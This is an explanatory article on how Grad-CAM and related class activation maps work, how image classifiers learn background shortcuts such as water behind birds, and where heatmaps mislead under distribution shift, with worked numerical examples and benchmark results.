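# Grad-CAM Heatmaps, Background Shortcuts and Distribution Shift

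## What are heatmaps, background shortcuts and distribution shift?

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) is a method for inspecting image classifiers, which are programs that take a picture and return a label such as "gull" or "pneumonia". For one picture and one label, it produces a heatmap, a coarse grid of numbers that scores how much each region of the picture counted towards the label. The grid is usually shown as a colour overlay, and papers also call it a saliency map or attention map. Grad-CAM is one of a family of methods called class activation maps. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe this family in *Attention IoU* as the most common way of making these heatmaps.

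When a classifier is given pictures unlike those it learned from, the bright part of the heatmap often falls on the background, such as the lake behind a duck. This sometimes means that the classifier learned to recognise lakes rather than ducks and will go wrong when a duck stands in a wood, but not always. Telling the cases apart takes some knowledge of how a classifier arrives at its answer.

### From pixels to probabilities

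A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A convolutional network, the type of classifier that Grad-CAM inspects, passes this grid through a stack of layers, each of which slides a set of small filters over the previous layer's output. At each position, a filter produces one number, which is large if the local pattern resembles the one the filter responds to and small otherwise. The pattern might be an edge or, in later layers, something like a patch of ripples. The grid of numbers from one filter is called a feature map. For a photograph 224 pixels wide and high, ResNet-50, a 50-layer network common in these experiments, ends with 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell corresponds to a patch of the photograph about 32 pixels across.

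To score a class, the network averages each feature map, multiplies each average by a weight learned for that class, and adds the products. The sum is the class's logit, a raw score that can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a classifier that is given an image of a dog on grass and returns logits of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. Softmax converts these to 35%, 42% and 23%, so the classifier predicts "cow". Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the percentages unchanged. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, point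 out that heatmap methods like Grad-CAM usually explain a single logit, while the prediction depends only on the gaps between logits.

A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. If raising one cell of a feature map by 0.01 raises the cow logit by 0.02, the gradient of the logit with respect to that cell is 2. Training uses gradients of the network's error with respect to its weights, while Grad-CAM uses gradients of one logit with respect to the feature maps to determine how heavily each map counts in the heatmap. A gradient is only guaranteed to be accurate for small changes, so it may not predict how the logit would change if the whole lake were removed from the picture.

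A heatmap is meant to show which places in the picture raised the score. Serianni and colleagues stress that it carries no information about colour, texture or shape, so a bright patch over a bird could come from a classifier that responds to the outline of the beak or one that responds to white plumage. If a legitimate feature and a misleading one are in the same place, the map cannot separate them. The resolution is also low. A 7-by-7 map has 49 numbers to cover the whole photograph, so a small bird shares its cells with the background.

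### Spurious cues, and why training rewards them

The grass in the dog example is a spurious cue, or shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In the imagined training set, cows always stand on grass, camels on sand and dogs on a floor. Outside that set, the animal's shape still predicts the label, but the ground does not. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses "spurious" more narrowly, for a feature that a classifier has come to treat as part of the class. The broader sense is more useful for reading heatmaps because it leaves open whether a particular classifier relies on the cue.

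The standard laboratory case is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) so that they could control the background. They cut birds out of photographs from one collection, using the outlines supplied with it, and pasted them onto scenes from another. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl (such as albatrosses, puffins and mallards) "waterbirds" and all other species "landbirds". The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

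Ordinary training on such data computes a cross-entropy loss for each image. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label (about 1.05 for a probability of 35%, about 0.1 for 90%). Training then adjusts the weights to make the average loss as small as possible, a procedure researchers call empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The loss does not depend on where in the picture the evidence came from. Setpal and Liu formalise this for networks whose last step is a plain weighted sum. In these networks, the logit is a sum of contributions, one per cell, and object and background cells are treated the same way, so a contribution from the water lowers the loss just as much as an equal contribution from the bird.

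So a rule that uses only the scenery is right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images and wrong on roughly 240 of 4,795. Training on those 240 pushes the network somewhat toward learning about birds, but a large network can also memorize them individually, so high training accuracy does not rule out a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 until it classified practically every training image correctly, including the rare combinations of bird and background, and it still failed on many new images of those combinations.

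The same thing happens without any pasting. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a collection of real photographs that contain a suspected cue but not the object. It reports that the cues heavily influenced all the classifiers trained only on the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes. The paper concludes that the problem lies mainly in the training set rather than in the classifier. Relying on context isn't always a fault. Lynch and colleagues note that people do it too, and they call a cue "harmful" only if it is enough to trigger the label when the object isn't in the picture.

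### Three kinds of distribution shift

A shortcut doesn't reduce a classifier's accuracy as long as new pictures resemble the ones it was trained on. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the training data and the data the classifier is later used on. The term covers at least three different things.

One kind of distribution shift is context shift, in which objects and backgrounds appear in new combinations. In Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds, every training image shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, and the classifier sees the opposite pairings only at test time. Either the bird or the background is therefore enough to predict the training labels, and cross-entropy alone does not favor using the bird.

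A change in the proportions of groups is milder. Every combination occurs in training, but some are rare, and the mix changes later. Ordinary Waterbirds is an example. It has four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 training images. In the test set, half of the landbirds and half of the waterbirds appear on each background. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images. The validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as when to stop training, has the same even split as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a typical application would not have such a validation set.

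Distribution shift can also come from a new source of data, such as another hospital or camera. Sharpness, contrast, the people or objects in the pictures and the frequency of each label may all change together, without anyone deliberately reversing a particular cue. Lynch and colleagues mention a satellite-image test of this type, in which the test pictures were taken several years after the training pictures. A classifier that ignores the background can still fail here because the object itself may look different.

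A method's success on one kind of distribution shift is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared a range of training methods on several test sets and found that methods that scored higher on Waterbirds tended to score lower on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings.

### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy hides shortcuts when the pictures that expose them are rare. Take an invented classifier and 1,000 photographs in roughly the mix of the Waterbirds training set:

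| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Waterbird on water | 240 | 228 | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Waterbird on land | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The classifier gets 963 right, an average of 96.3%. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, on waterbirds on land. If the groups were equal in size, the same classifier would average about 82%, and its worst-group accuracy would still be 60%. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports a similar drop in real results on Waterbirds, where ordinary training averages 98.1% with the groups in their training proportions and 88.1% with equal proportions. Worst-group accuracy is 70.7%.

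Published averages for Waterbirds therefore need some care. Sagawa and colleagues weight the test groups by their training proportions before averaging, so a high average mostly reflects the two common groups. Worst-group accuracy is also limited, because somebody must define the groups first. Sagawa and colleagues defined theirs from prior knowledge of the cue. If nobody suspects a shortcut, it has no group, and the measure can miss it.

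### Test sets beyond Waterbirds

Lynch and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to create Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six settings (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). They ran a captioning program on each image and kept only those whose captions contained required words such as "dog". The final dataset has 152,064 images.

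Its one-to-one version ties each breed to one setting. In the easy variant, 97% of bulldogs in one part of the training data are in the desert and 3% are on the beach, a background that all breeds share. In the other part, the split is 87% to 13%. In the test, every bulldog stands on dirt, the background paired with labradors in training. The many-to-many version ties pairs of breeds to pairs of settings. In its hard variant, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and snow in training, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. The test swaps the two pairs' settings, so the background is misleading and not just uninformative. The labels "easy" and "hard" reflect how an ordinarily trained model scored, and the paper offers no theory of why one arrangement is harder.

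*ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) introduces a test-only set for ImageNet, made by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and putting them on real scenes, textures, plain white or black, or random noise. It has 434,121 images, including the unaltered photographs. Cutting an object out can damage it, so people graded the quality of the cut-outs for every class, from "bad" to "very good". Averaged over all the models tested, accuracy drops most for the maypole, whose cut-outs received the second-lowest grade, "questionable". A maypole without its ribbons and dancers may be hard to recognise, so this drop is poor evidence of a background shortcut.

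*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) provides object masks, which mark the pixels that belong to the object, for 15 ImageNet classes with very strong spurious cues, including snorkel. The objects tend to be small and off-centre; Setpal and Liu put their average share of the picture at about 14%. With the masks, an experimenter can grey out the snorkel, leave the surroundings alone, and check whether the classifier still predicts "snorkel". If it regularly does, the surroundings are enough to produce that prediction. Moayeri and colleagues also measure how far Grad-CAM heatmaps overlap the masks, and the results need not agree with those of the greying-out test.

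### Three questions to keep apart

That possible disagreement is the reason to keep three questions separate: which regions the heatmap highlights, what the model uses (meaning that changing it would change the output), and how the model performs on new data.

A classifier's performance doesn't show which parts of an image it uses. Serianni and colleagues describe three classifiers that might all do badly on landbirds over water. The first responds to the water as a whole, and the second to a particular object in the scene, such as a boat. The third uses only the bird, but the landbirds over water happen to be in flight, a pose in which it never learned to recognise them. All three could have the same worst-group accuracy, though only the first two have a background problem. A heatmap may suggest which kind of classifier a model is. The same team rebuilt Waterbirds with the match between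 bird and scene set at levels from 50% to 100%. As the match increased, both the heatmaps' overlap with the bird and the worst-group accuracy fell. These results are averages over thousands of images and 20 trained models per level, on data with a single planted cue, so they don't show that one heatmap of one photograph can be trusted.

Relying on spurious cues also does not determine how well a model will perform. Lin and colleagues extend their example with a second classifier, which uses fur instead of background. The same dog on the grass has brown fur like a camel's, and this classifier gives dog, cow and camel the logits 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The first classifier wrongly predicts "cow" and the second "camel", but averaging their logits gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined model correctly predicts "dog". It relies on more spurious cues than either classifier alone, but each cue has less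 weight. The team found the same pattern in real networks, where a blend of two models correctly classified a substantial number of shifted images that both had misclassified.

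## How does Grad-CAM compute a heatmap?

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM is easier to understand because it needs only the feature maps and the network's learned weights. On ResNet-50, the two methods produce almost the same heatmap.

### Class activation mapping

CAM works on networks that end the way ResNet-50 does, with an average over each feature map (global average pooling) and then a weighted sum of those averages (a linear layer). For one chosen class, let Aₖ(i, j) be the number in row i and column j of feature map k, and let wₖ be the weight that links this map to the class. Let Z be the number of cells in a map, which is 49 on a 7-by-7 grid. The logit y is then

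y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

where Σ means "add up over". The order of addition doesn't matter, so adding across the maps first, cell by cell, and averaging over the cells afterwards gives the same number:

y = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ( Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

The expression in the large brackets has one value per cell, and the grid of these values is the class activation map. The map's average is exactly the logit, so CAM divides the whole score among the cells. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each logit. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it made almost no difference to classification.

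The example maps tend to highlight the most distinctive part of an object, such as a hen's head or a barbell's plates, so a map that covers only part of an object is normal.

CAM's drawback is that it requires the network to have this particular ending. AlexNet and VGG-16, two widely used networks of the time, end in several fully connected layers, where every output has a separate weight for every input, so no single weight links a feature map to a class. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with global average pooling and one linear layer, then retrained the networks. Most of them lost 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy, but AlexNet's error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and the team added two convolutional layers to bring it back down to 44.9%. The heatmaps also describe the rebuilt network, so they are little help to someone who wants to inspect the original.

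### Replacing the learned weights with gradients

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by replacing the learned weight with a gradient, which can be computed for any network trained by gradient descent.

The user first picks a class and a convolutional layer, normally the last one. The software runs the photograph through the network and stores that layer's feature maps. It then works backwards from the logit of the chosen class, before the softmax, and computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell of every map. For the last layer of ResNet-50, that makes 2,048 × 49, or about 100,000 gradients. Averaging them over the cells of each map leaves one weight per map:

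αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The software multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

heatmap(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

The remaining steps are for display. The software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. It then rescales the values, usually so that the largest becomes 1, and lays them over the photograph as colours.

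Computing the heatmap takes one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass, with no retraining. The backward pass can start from a class logit or from another output, such as the score of a word in an image caption.

Grad-CAM and CAM agree when global average pooling and one linear layer follow the chosen layer. Raising one cell of map k by one unit raises the map's average by 1/Z and the logit by wₖ/Z. The gradient is therefore wₖ/Z in every cell, so averaging leaves it unchanged and αₖ = wₖ/Z. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by Z, and rescaling removes this constant. On the last layer of ResNet-50, the gradient is also accurate for changes of any size in the feature maps, because the rest of the computation is a weighted sum. In VGG-16, the gradient can vary across a map, and averaging discards that variation, which is one source of error.

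Most later methods in the family change only the weights. Omae and Takahashi (2025) list eleven of them in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*. Ablation-CAM, for example, sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the change in the score as that map's weight, so it needs no gradients. The original Grad-CAM was still the most cited method in the family in July 2025, with 31,032 citations, compared with 3,748 for Grad-CAM++, the next most cited.

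### A worked example

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer produces 2 by 2 feature maps, one of which responds to birds and another to water. For a photograph with a duck at the upper left and water along the bottom, the bird map is [4, 0; 0, 0] and the water map is [0, 0; 2, 2], where semicolons separate the rows. For the class "waterbird", the linear layer gives the bird map a weight of 1 and the water map a weight of 2.

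The bird map [4, 0; 0, 0] and the water map [0, 0; 2, 2] each average 1. Their weights are 1 and 2, so the waterbird logit is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and two thirds of it comes from the water. The gradient for each cell is its map's weight divided by the four cells, which gives 0.25 for the bird map and 0.5 for the water map. The heatmap is therefore 0.25 × [4, 0; 0, 0] + 0.5 × [0, 0; 2, 2] = [1, 0; 1, 1]. Its cells add up to 3, the same as the logit, and the water cells account for 2 of the 3.

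The heatmap is correct here but easy to misread. The duck's cell is as bright as each water cell, so looking for the brightest spot gives a tie. The reader sees the water's larger share only by adding up the brightness over the whole area.

If the same duck is on land, the water map is zero everywhere, and a third feature map, which responds to land, is [0, 0; 2, 2]. This land map has a weight of −2 for "waterbird" and +2 for "landbird". The bird map still has a weight of 1 for "waterbird" but 0 for "landbird", so the landbird logit depends entirely on the ground. The waterbird logit is 1 − 2 = −1 and the landbird logit is 0 + 2 = 2. If these are the only two classes, softmax gives the wrong class, "landbird", a probability of about 95%.

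| Photograph | Class explained | Logit | Map before the ReLU | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on water | Waterbird | 3 | [1, 0; 1, 1] | [1, 0; 1, 1] |
| Duck on land | Waterbird | −1 | [1, 0; −1, −1] | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
| Duck on land | Landbird | 2 | [0, 0; 1, 1] | [0, 0; 1, 1] |

For the duck on land, the waterbird heatmap highlights only the duck, while the landbird heatmap highlights only the land. Both are correct for the same photograph and network. Someone who sees only the heatmap for the true label, waterbird, may conclude that the network ignored the background, although the land caused the error. A published heatmap of a misclassified picture is therefore hard to interpret unless the caption names the class.

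The same effect appears in real networks, though it is usually less stark. Zhou and colleagues drew maps for a network's five highest-scoring classes on one photograph of a domed building. The map for "dome" covered the round upper part, and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for both the correct class and the predicted one when they examined VGG-16's mistakes. It is sensible to draw both when looking for shortcuts.

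### What the ReLU removes

In the waterbird heatmap for the duck on land, the ReLU set the two negative cells to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU to show only what raises the score, and they expect negative regions to belong to other objects in the picture. When they tested software that drew a box around the object using only the heatmap, removing the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%.

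That result supports using the ReLU to find objects. It gives weaker support for using the ReLU to find shortcuts, because the investigator may need to see the evidence against a class. The land lowered the waterbird logit from 1 to −1, but the finished heatmap doesn't show this effect.

One of several ways to make the land reappear in the heatmap is to reverse the sign of the gradients before the remaining steps. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation. For "waterbird" it is [0, 0; 1, 1], which highlights the land as the region whose removal would make the network more confident in that class. In the example, setting the land map to zero raises the waterbird logit to 1 and lowers the landbird logit to 0, so the prediction becomes correct.

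Another option is to explain the gap between the two logits, since the prediction depends only on such gaps, as Setpal and Liu point out. Subtracting the unrectified waterbird map from the landbird map gives [−1, 0; 2, 2], whose entries sum to the gap of 3. This grid shows that the land moved the decision towards "landbird" and the duck moved it, less strongly, towards "waterbird".

A third option is to take the absolute value of each gradient, which turns the waterbird heatmap into [1, 0; 1, 1]. The land is visible again, but the heatmap doesn't show that it counted against the class. In the box-drawing test, absolute gradients had an error of 58.19%, slightly lower than the standard method's. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the signs anyway, because the maps looked somewhat worse without them. They add that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the test barely measures whether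 a map can separate one class from another.

### The layer and the grid

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, and the choice affects the heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last one as a compromise. Late layers respond to larger and more meaningful patterns, such as parts of an object, and still roughly record where those patterns are, which fully connected layers do not. When the team drew maps for "tiger cat" from successively earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, the highlights moved further from the cat. A cell in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the photograph and responds to local detail that many classes share. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps highlighted the right animal throughout the last group of layers but not in earlier groups, which have a finer grid. Scattered highlights on the background can therefore come from the choice of layer, and two models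 can be compared fairly only if their maps come from equivalent layers.

Using the last layer gives the heatmap a coarse grid, with 7 by 7 cells for ResNet-50 and 14 by 14 for VGG-16. Zhou and colleagues removed some late layers from GoogLeNet, which raised its grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The error rate for locating objects, with five guesses allowed, fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the altered network was slightly worse at classification. They attribute the improvement to the finer grid, which is plausible, but they had also changed the layers in other ways. Even a 14 by 14 grid can be too coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph in which the heatmap missed the bicycles, and suggest that the frames were too thin for the grid.

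Coarse cells can also hide evidence, because positive and negative contributions within a cell cancel before the ReLU. Suppose the duck on land stands lower in the picture, so that the bird map is [0, 0; 4, 0] and the duck shares a cell with the land. For "waterbird", the duck adds 1 to that cell and the land subtracts 1, leaving 0. The other land cell is negative, so the ReLU sets it to 0. The whole heatmap is then blank, although the logit is still −1.

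Enlarging the grid then makes the map look more precise than it is. Interpolation turns 49 numbers into a smooth map with no visible cell borders and spreads colour into neighbouring cells. In the landbird heatmap, [0, 0; 1, 1], the upper cells are zero, but the enlarged map has a value of 0.5 halfway between the two rows. The lower part of the duck's cell therefore picks up colour, although the duck contributed nothing to the landbird logit. When an object is small, a highlight that overlaps its edge could come from the object or the background beside it. Later methods try to sharpen the maps. *CAMERAS* combines feature maps and gradients from several image scales, and reports up to 27.5% fewer errors than earlier methods on the pointing game, a localisation test.

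### The colour scale

Rescaling each heatmap separately hides how strong the evidence was. If every activation in the first example were a tenth as large, the waterbird logit would be 0.3 instead of 3, but the rescaled heatmap would be identical. The "waterbird" heatmap for the duck on land also reaches full brightness, even though the logit is negative.

Rescaling also makes brightness hard to compare between pictures. Suppose the duck on water is closer to the camera and the bird map becomes [16, 0; 0, 0], while the water map stays the same. The heatmap is now [4, 0; 1, 1], which rescales to [1, 0; 0.25, 0.25]. The water looks a quarter as bright as it did in the first picture, but it still adds 2 to the logit. The same problem can arise when comparing two models on one photograph. A fainter background may mean that one model uses the background less than the other, or that it uses the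 background just as much but responds more strongly to the object. Comparing the maps before rescaling would distinguish these cases.

Grad-CAM can produce a sharp heatmap over an object even when the model gives the object's class almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals. The researchers present this as robustness to the manipulation, which is fair as far as locating the animals goes.

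### The original tests

Selvaraju and colleagues measured how often the maps located the object, which tests alignment, and how well the maps matched the effect of covering parts of the picture, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. They also studied user trust and demonstrated the method on a classifier of doctors and nurses.

The main box-drawing test on ImageNet kept the parts of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. With VGG-16 the error rate was 56.5%, slightly better than CAM at 57.2%. (The error rates in the ReLU comparison are higher because it used a single crop of each picture instead of ten.) A wrong class counts as an error in this test, whatever the box looks like, and VGG-16 got the class wrong on 30.4% of the pictures. So the box was good enough in about 62% of the pictures that the network classified correctly. That is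 impressive for a network that never saw a box in training, but many maps still did not outline the object well.

The pointing game comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which also introduced the main rival method, c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability). This method passes probabilities from the output back through the network's positive connections. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) explains that the contrastive step cancels the winning neurons that competing classes share and strengthens those specific to one class. In the original game, the experimenter gives the method the name of an object in the picture and finds the brightest point of the resulting heatmap. The point is a hit if it falls on an instance of that object and a miss otherwise.

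Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules to penalise maps that highlight something for an absent object. They drew maps for the classifier's five most probable classes and let each method reject a class if its map's maximum was below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent class also counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. The main text names GoogLeNet as the network, but the appendix of the paper's later version names VGG-16. Because the score includes correct rejections, it does not mean that the brightest point was on the object 70.58% of the time. The rejections also depended on each map's maximum, which a reader cannot see once the maps are rescaled to the same range.

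A highlight on the background counts as a failure in both localisation tests. But if the network uses the background, a faithful heatmap should highlight it and therefore fail. In the first duck example, a slightly stronger response to the water would move the brightest point off the duck, and the pointing game would record a miss even though the heatmap had located most of the evidence.

The occlusion test avoids this problem because it uses the network's own behaviour as the reference. The experimenter covers one patch of the picture, records how much the class score drops, and repeats this across the picture. The result is a second map, independent of gradients, that shows which patches the score depends on. Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with each method's heatmap on 2,510 pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, and averaged the rank correlations:

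| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

Guided Backpropagation scores individual pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those scores by the Grad-CAM map to add fine detail. The paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than the earlier methods. The numbers support that comparison, but the rank correlation of 0.254 between the heatmap and the occlusion map is weak. A correlation of 1 would mean that both maps put all regions in the same order of importance, and 0 would mean that the orders are unrelated. Squaring 0.254 gives about 0.06, so one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. By a rough conversion, the maps would put two randomly chosen regions in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by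 chance.

Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion map rather than from Grad-CAM. In the duck example the two maps would match perfectly, because covering a cell removes exactly that cell's contribution. In a real network, covering a patch also changes the activations around it, and the network may respond to the unfamiliar shape of the cover. The occlusion map also depends on the size of the patch. The team tried six sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels across, and preferred 35 because it gave a good balance between sharp and smooth maps. The correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion was much higher, at 0.60, on a different task in which a network answers questions about a picture, so the figure of 0.254 may not carry over to other networks and datasets.

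## Can Grad-CAM point at a background the model does not use, or miss one it does?

Grad-CAM can highlight a background that has no effect on the model's output (a false alarm), or highlight only the object when changing the background would change the output (a false reassurance). On the last layer of ResNet-50, Grad-CAM divides a logit exactly among the heatmap's cells before the ReLU is applied. This rules out one source of error but leaves several others, and in many networks the division is not exact.

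### Averaging the gradients

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients, and applies that weight to every cell in the map. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that this averaging can make Grad-CAM highlight regions the model did not use.

Suppose a picture has two cells, with the object on the left and the background on the right. The network's only feature map is [2, 2], and the gradients of the logit are [2, 0], so the network uses the map only in the object cell. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives the true contributions, [4, 0]. Grad-CAM first averages the gradients to 1 and then multiplies the whole map by 1, which gives [2, 2] and puts half of the heatmap on a background that the network does not use.

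Averaging the gradients can also hide a background that the model uses. Suppose the feature map is [4, 1], with the object in the first cell and the background in the second, and the gradients are [0, 4]. The true contributions are [0, 4], all from the background. Grad-CAM's weight is 2, so its heatmap is [8, 2], four times as bright on the object. With gradients of [2, −2], the weight is zero and the feature map adds nothing to the heatmap. Grad-CAM can rescale a feature map or flip all its signs, but it can't weight one cell differently from another.

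Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies cell by cell:

HiResCAM(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

As with Grad-CAM, the software normally applies a ReLU and rescales the result for display.

HiResCAM is guaranteed to recover the terms a network adds up to produce a logit if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In such a network, the logit is a sum of activations, each multiplied by a fixed weight, plus a bias. The gradient for each activation is its weight, so the cells of the HiResCAM map sum to the logit minus the bias. The guarantee doesn't cover earlier layers or networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, because the gradient there can change with the activations. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with a comparable guarantee for every network and layer.

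A network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer also meets the condition. Averaging the gradients at the last layer before the pooling changes nothing, as the earlier comparison with CAM showed, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map there. Standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end this way, so the averaging error can arise only in networks with other endings or in heatmaps from earlier layers.

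To measure the error, Draelos and Carin removed the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that both ended in one fully connected layer. On 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, they computed the distance between each heatmap and the contributions the network had added up. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across the 20 object classes. HiResCAM's was zero, but this follows from the proof and isn't an independent finding.

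The direction of the error matters more for someone looking for shortcuts. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps side by side for 250 image-class pairs, without naming the methods. In 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped the object masks slightly better on the altered ResNet, with an average IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Both maps came from the same network, so Grad-CAM's averaging had moved the highlight towards the object without any change in what the network used. In one example, Grad-CAM suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed contributions from elsewhere in the photograph. On these networks, averaging may have hidden background use more often than it falsely indicated it.

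Draelos and Carin also take HiResCAM's low IoU as a sign that the networks relied partly on the background. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a network used only a dog's head, its heatmap would also have a low IoU with the whole dog.

Grad-CAM can also highlight areas that a network does not use. Draelos and Carin compared it with HiResCAM on a network trained to detect abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network because it seemed to use the wrong organ.

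### Highlighting a region that cannot affect the output

Those comparisons use HiResCAM as the reference. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, needed no reference because they built a network that cannot use part of the picture, so any highlight in that part is a false positive.

They started from VGG-16 and removed its last pooling step, which left a final grid of 14 by 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed all the weights attached to the lowest nine rows of the grid at zero, so only the top five rows could affect the prediction. They traced the connections back to the photograph and found that the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, 24% of the area, had no path to the output. The network still learned to classify ImageNet reasonably well, with 66.5% accuracy compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

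The researchers then made two sets of 100 test pictures, each showing two animals of the same class, one above the other. They made each picture in the first set by joining parts of two ImageNet photographs, and generated the second set with DALL·E 3. The lower animal lay mostly in the unused strip. For each heatmap, they took the square root of the sum of squared values inside the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map.

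| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

A uniform heatmap would score about 49% on this measure, because the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM's maps therefore favoured the part of the picture that the network used, but they also noticeably highlighted an animal that could not have influenced the result. The scores varied a lot between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points on the joined photographs.

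The cause is the same as in the two-cell example. The upper animal activates certain feature maps, and the gradients in the top rows give those maps positive weights. The lower animal activates the same maps, so Grad-CAM highlights it too, although its own gradients are zero. Ablation-CAM doesn't use gradients, but it also gives each feature map one weight for the whole picture. HiResCAM doesn't average the gradients, so they stay zero at the lower animal. Grad-CAM could also wrongly highlight a background that resembles the object, such as a duck's reflection in a lake.

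Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for a small network with random weights, made of one convolutional layer and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the picture. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive in any unused cell whose patch of the picture isn't blank. This result is weaker than it may seem, because before training the weighted sum in an unused cell is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU turns the negative sums into zero, so the average over many random networks has to be positive. The experiment with the trained network is better evidence. It shows that Grad-CAM can strongly highlight areas the network doesn't use, but not how often this happens in an ordinary VGG-16, where no weights have been forced to zero.

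### Evidence that all classes share

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM each explain one class's logit, but the predicted probabilities depend on the differences between logits. Setpal and Liu prove that a map for one class can therefore mislead even if it accounts for that class's logit perfectly.

Adding the same grid of numbers, M, to the HiResCAM map of every class for one picture raises every logit by the same amount, *a*, which is the sum of the cells in M. In the softmax, this multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by *e*ᵃ, which cancels. The probabilities are the same for every M, so they don't determine the map of any single class.

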